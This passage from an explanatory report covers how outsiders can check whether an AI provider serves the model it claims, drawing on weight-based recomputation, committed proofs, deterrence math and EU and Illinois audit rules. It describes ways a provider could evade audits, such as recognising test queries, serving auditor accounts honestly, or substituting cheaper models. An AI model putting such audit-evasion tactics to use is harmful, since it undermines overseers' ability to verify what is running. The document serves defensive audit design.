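The method requires the weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. The provider also has to let users set the seed and disclose how it generates the noise. At temperature zero there is no noise, so an auditor can already check open models this way. However, Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could reserve the original model for requests at that temperature.

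A second version of the method, Activation-DiFR, needs no shared seed. The provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal activity with each answer, and two tokens are enough to detect a 4-bit version. The record shows that the original model processed the answer but not that it wrote it, since a cheaper model could have written the answer first. Karvonen and colleagues argue that running both models would remove the saving. But they also report that processing finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it, so a provider might still save money.

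### Proofs on demand

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose a method for closed models.

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model's full-precision weights.
2. With every answer, it sends a hash of the scores behind each token. It cannot change these scores later without detection.
3. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals that the query was a test and asks for a proof.
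4. The provider repeats the computation with the weights it committed to. It proves how far the recorded scores are from the recomputed ones, without revealing the weights.

R²esPIR also makes the provider fix its answers in advance, but in that design the provider knows all the questions belong to an audit. Here, the provider must commit before it learns that a particular query is a test.

The auditor needs proofs for only a small sample of answers. Suppose the provider uses a compressed model for 10% of requests, and the check can identify 1% of that model's answers. Each audited query then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, and 3,000 queries together have a 95% chance. In experiments on four open models, the check identified between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from 8-bit versions. For the two models that Guo and colleagues replaced with smaller ones, it identified between 42% and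 99% of answers. At 42%, about 70 audited queries would give the same 95% chance.

The check is estimated to wrongly flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000. This is an extrapolation from a few thousand honest answers, none of which the check flagged.

Recording the scores slowed the service by 1% or less, but each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. In the experiments, the proofs came from a protected region of an Intel processor, so an auditor would still have to trust Intel, although the paper's abstract describes the method as working without trusted hardware. A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove that need for trust because it relies on mathematics alone. However, Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one such system would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

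Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider cannot distinguish audit queries from ordinary ones, so the argument at the start of this section applies to their method too. Their method does make audit queries easier to hide, because a query has to pass as ordinary only until the provider has answered it. But each request for a proof reveals an auditor's account, and the provider can serve that account honestly from then on.

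One solution would be to let ordinary customers ask for proofs. The provider already has to keep its records for a while in case a user requests an audit. To limit the work, a public random number could determine which recent answers need a proof. Any query might then become a test, so the provider would have no separate group of test queries to recognise.

The method also assumes that the provider cheats only to save or make money. A provider that wanted to hide a safety problem might spend more on evading the audit than it saved by cheating.

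### System prompts and missing version records

Trusted hardware detects a new system prompt only if the prompt is part of the code and data it measures. If another server adds the prompt before the request arrives, its hash stays the same. DiFR and IMMACULATE recompute the answer from a known input, so an undisclosed system prompt could instead cause a false accusation, as it can with text-based tests.

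*AEX* (2026) proposes signed records that link each request to its answer and distinguish changes the user has accepted from unauthorised ones. Such records could reveal that a reseller had altered a request on its way to the developer, but they would not show that the developer's own statements were true.

An auditor may also want to know whether the served model is the one the developer tested for safety. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a review presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined public documentation from seven developers and six hosting companies. Fully linking a served model to an evaluated one would require an identifier for the evaluated version, a matching identifier in the API, and a clear statement of which changes trigger a new evaluation. None of the 13 providers documented all of this. The review also found that behaviour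 varied between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, and between languages within one deployment. Without a documented link, it could not determine what caused these differences.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about nine developers. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none lets an outsider confirm that an API answer came from the evaluated version. Anthropic came closest, because its documents name a fixed version that customers can use, although some results come from other internal versions. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months.

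The missing information is often feasible to publish, but these gaps don't show that any provider swapped a model. The hosting company Replicate, for example, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link they found, but without attestation or a proof, users still have to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies.

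### How large a penalty deters cheating

An auditor who can't detect every violation may still make cheating unprofitable. Game theorists study this problem as an *inspection game*. In each period, the provider either complies or cheats, and cheating brings a gain G. The auditor tests a random share a of periods and detects a violation with probability d. If the penalty is F, cheating doesn't pay when

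a × d × F > G.

If audits cover 20% of periods and detect half of the violations in those periods, the provider gets caught in 10% of the periods in which it cheats. To deter cheating, the penalty must then exceed ten times the gain, or nine times if the provider also has to give up the gain.

False alarms weaken deterrence because an honest provider sometimes pays the penalty too. With a false-alarm rate of α, the condition becomes

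F > G / [a(d − α)].

The table shows the smallest penalty that deters cheating, as a multiple of the gain, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Chance that an audit detects a violation | Audits in 20% of periods | Audits in 50% of periods | Audits in every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.6 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 11 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| 5% | No penalty is enough | No penalty is enough | No penalty is enough |

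The last row describes a provider that recognises every test query. It fails an audit no more often than an honest provider, so a higher fine cannot deter it.

The auditor can announce how often audits will happen, but must keep their timing secret and commit to the announced rate. If audits are expensive, an auditor who believes the penalty has deterred everyone will be tempted to stop testing, which would make cheating worthwhile again.

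### Do audit laws allow surprise tests?

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. To get access to a model, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies how and by when the provider must grant it. Before that, Article 92 of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, allows the EU's AI Office to start a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its testing and safeguards. Providers can also raise concerns about the outside experts the Commission appoints, so they can learn who the experts are.

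These audits are declared, and the regulation's articles on evaluations do not provide for unannounced or hidden tests. But they allow the Commission to require a provider to disable any logs that would record the Commission's access. This would reduce the exposure of test items if the provider complied.

The Commission can also request the weights, access to the hosting infrastructure, and the same access as the provider's employees. It could therefore look for evidence beyond the answers to its own queries, for example by inspecting the software that routes requests or by using the weights to check answers that ordinary users had received. The regulation doesn't mention either check specifically.

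In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and covers frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The developer hires an auditor to check its compliance with the law each year, so it knows about the audit in advance. LegiScan's summary of the bill (*IL SB0315*, 2026) mentions rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, but not unannounced tests. The summary may omit details, so it is weaker evidence than the text of the EU regulation.

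The maximum penalty in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law requires a report before a developer deploys a substantially modified frontier model, so a hidden change might count as a violation. If the yearly audit had a 50% chance of detecting the change and a 5% false-alarm rate, a $1 million fine would deter the developer only if it gained less than $450,000 from the change, which is under 0.1% of the revenue at which the audit duty begins.

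Evaluators who work inside an AI company cannot easily run hidden tests, because the staff know who they are. Outside colleagues could instead send ordinary-looking queries through the public API, and the evaluators could then check which model answered each one. This would require access to the company's serving records and an agreement that the company would not learn about the queries beforehand.

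Outside auditors can send hidden queries without any legal mandate, but doing so may break the provider's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read to cover it. Cohere prohibits it explicitly, and the other five restrict the use of their services for competing products. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access under such a rule, and benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports.

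Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. One possible condition is that testers notify the provider within a fixed period. For a hidden change test, the law would have to let testers give that notice after they had collected the answers.
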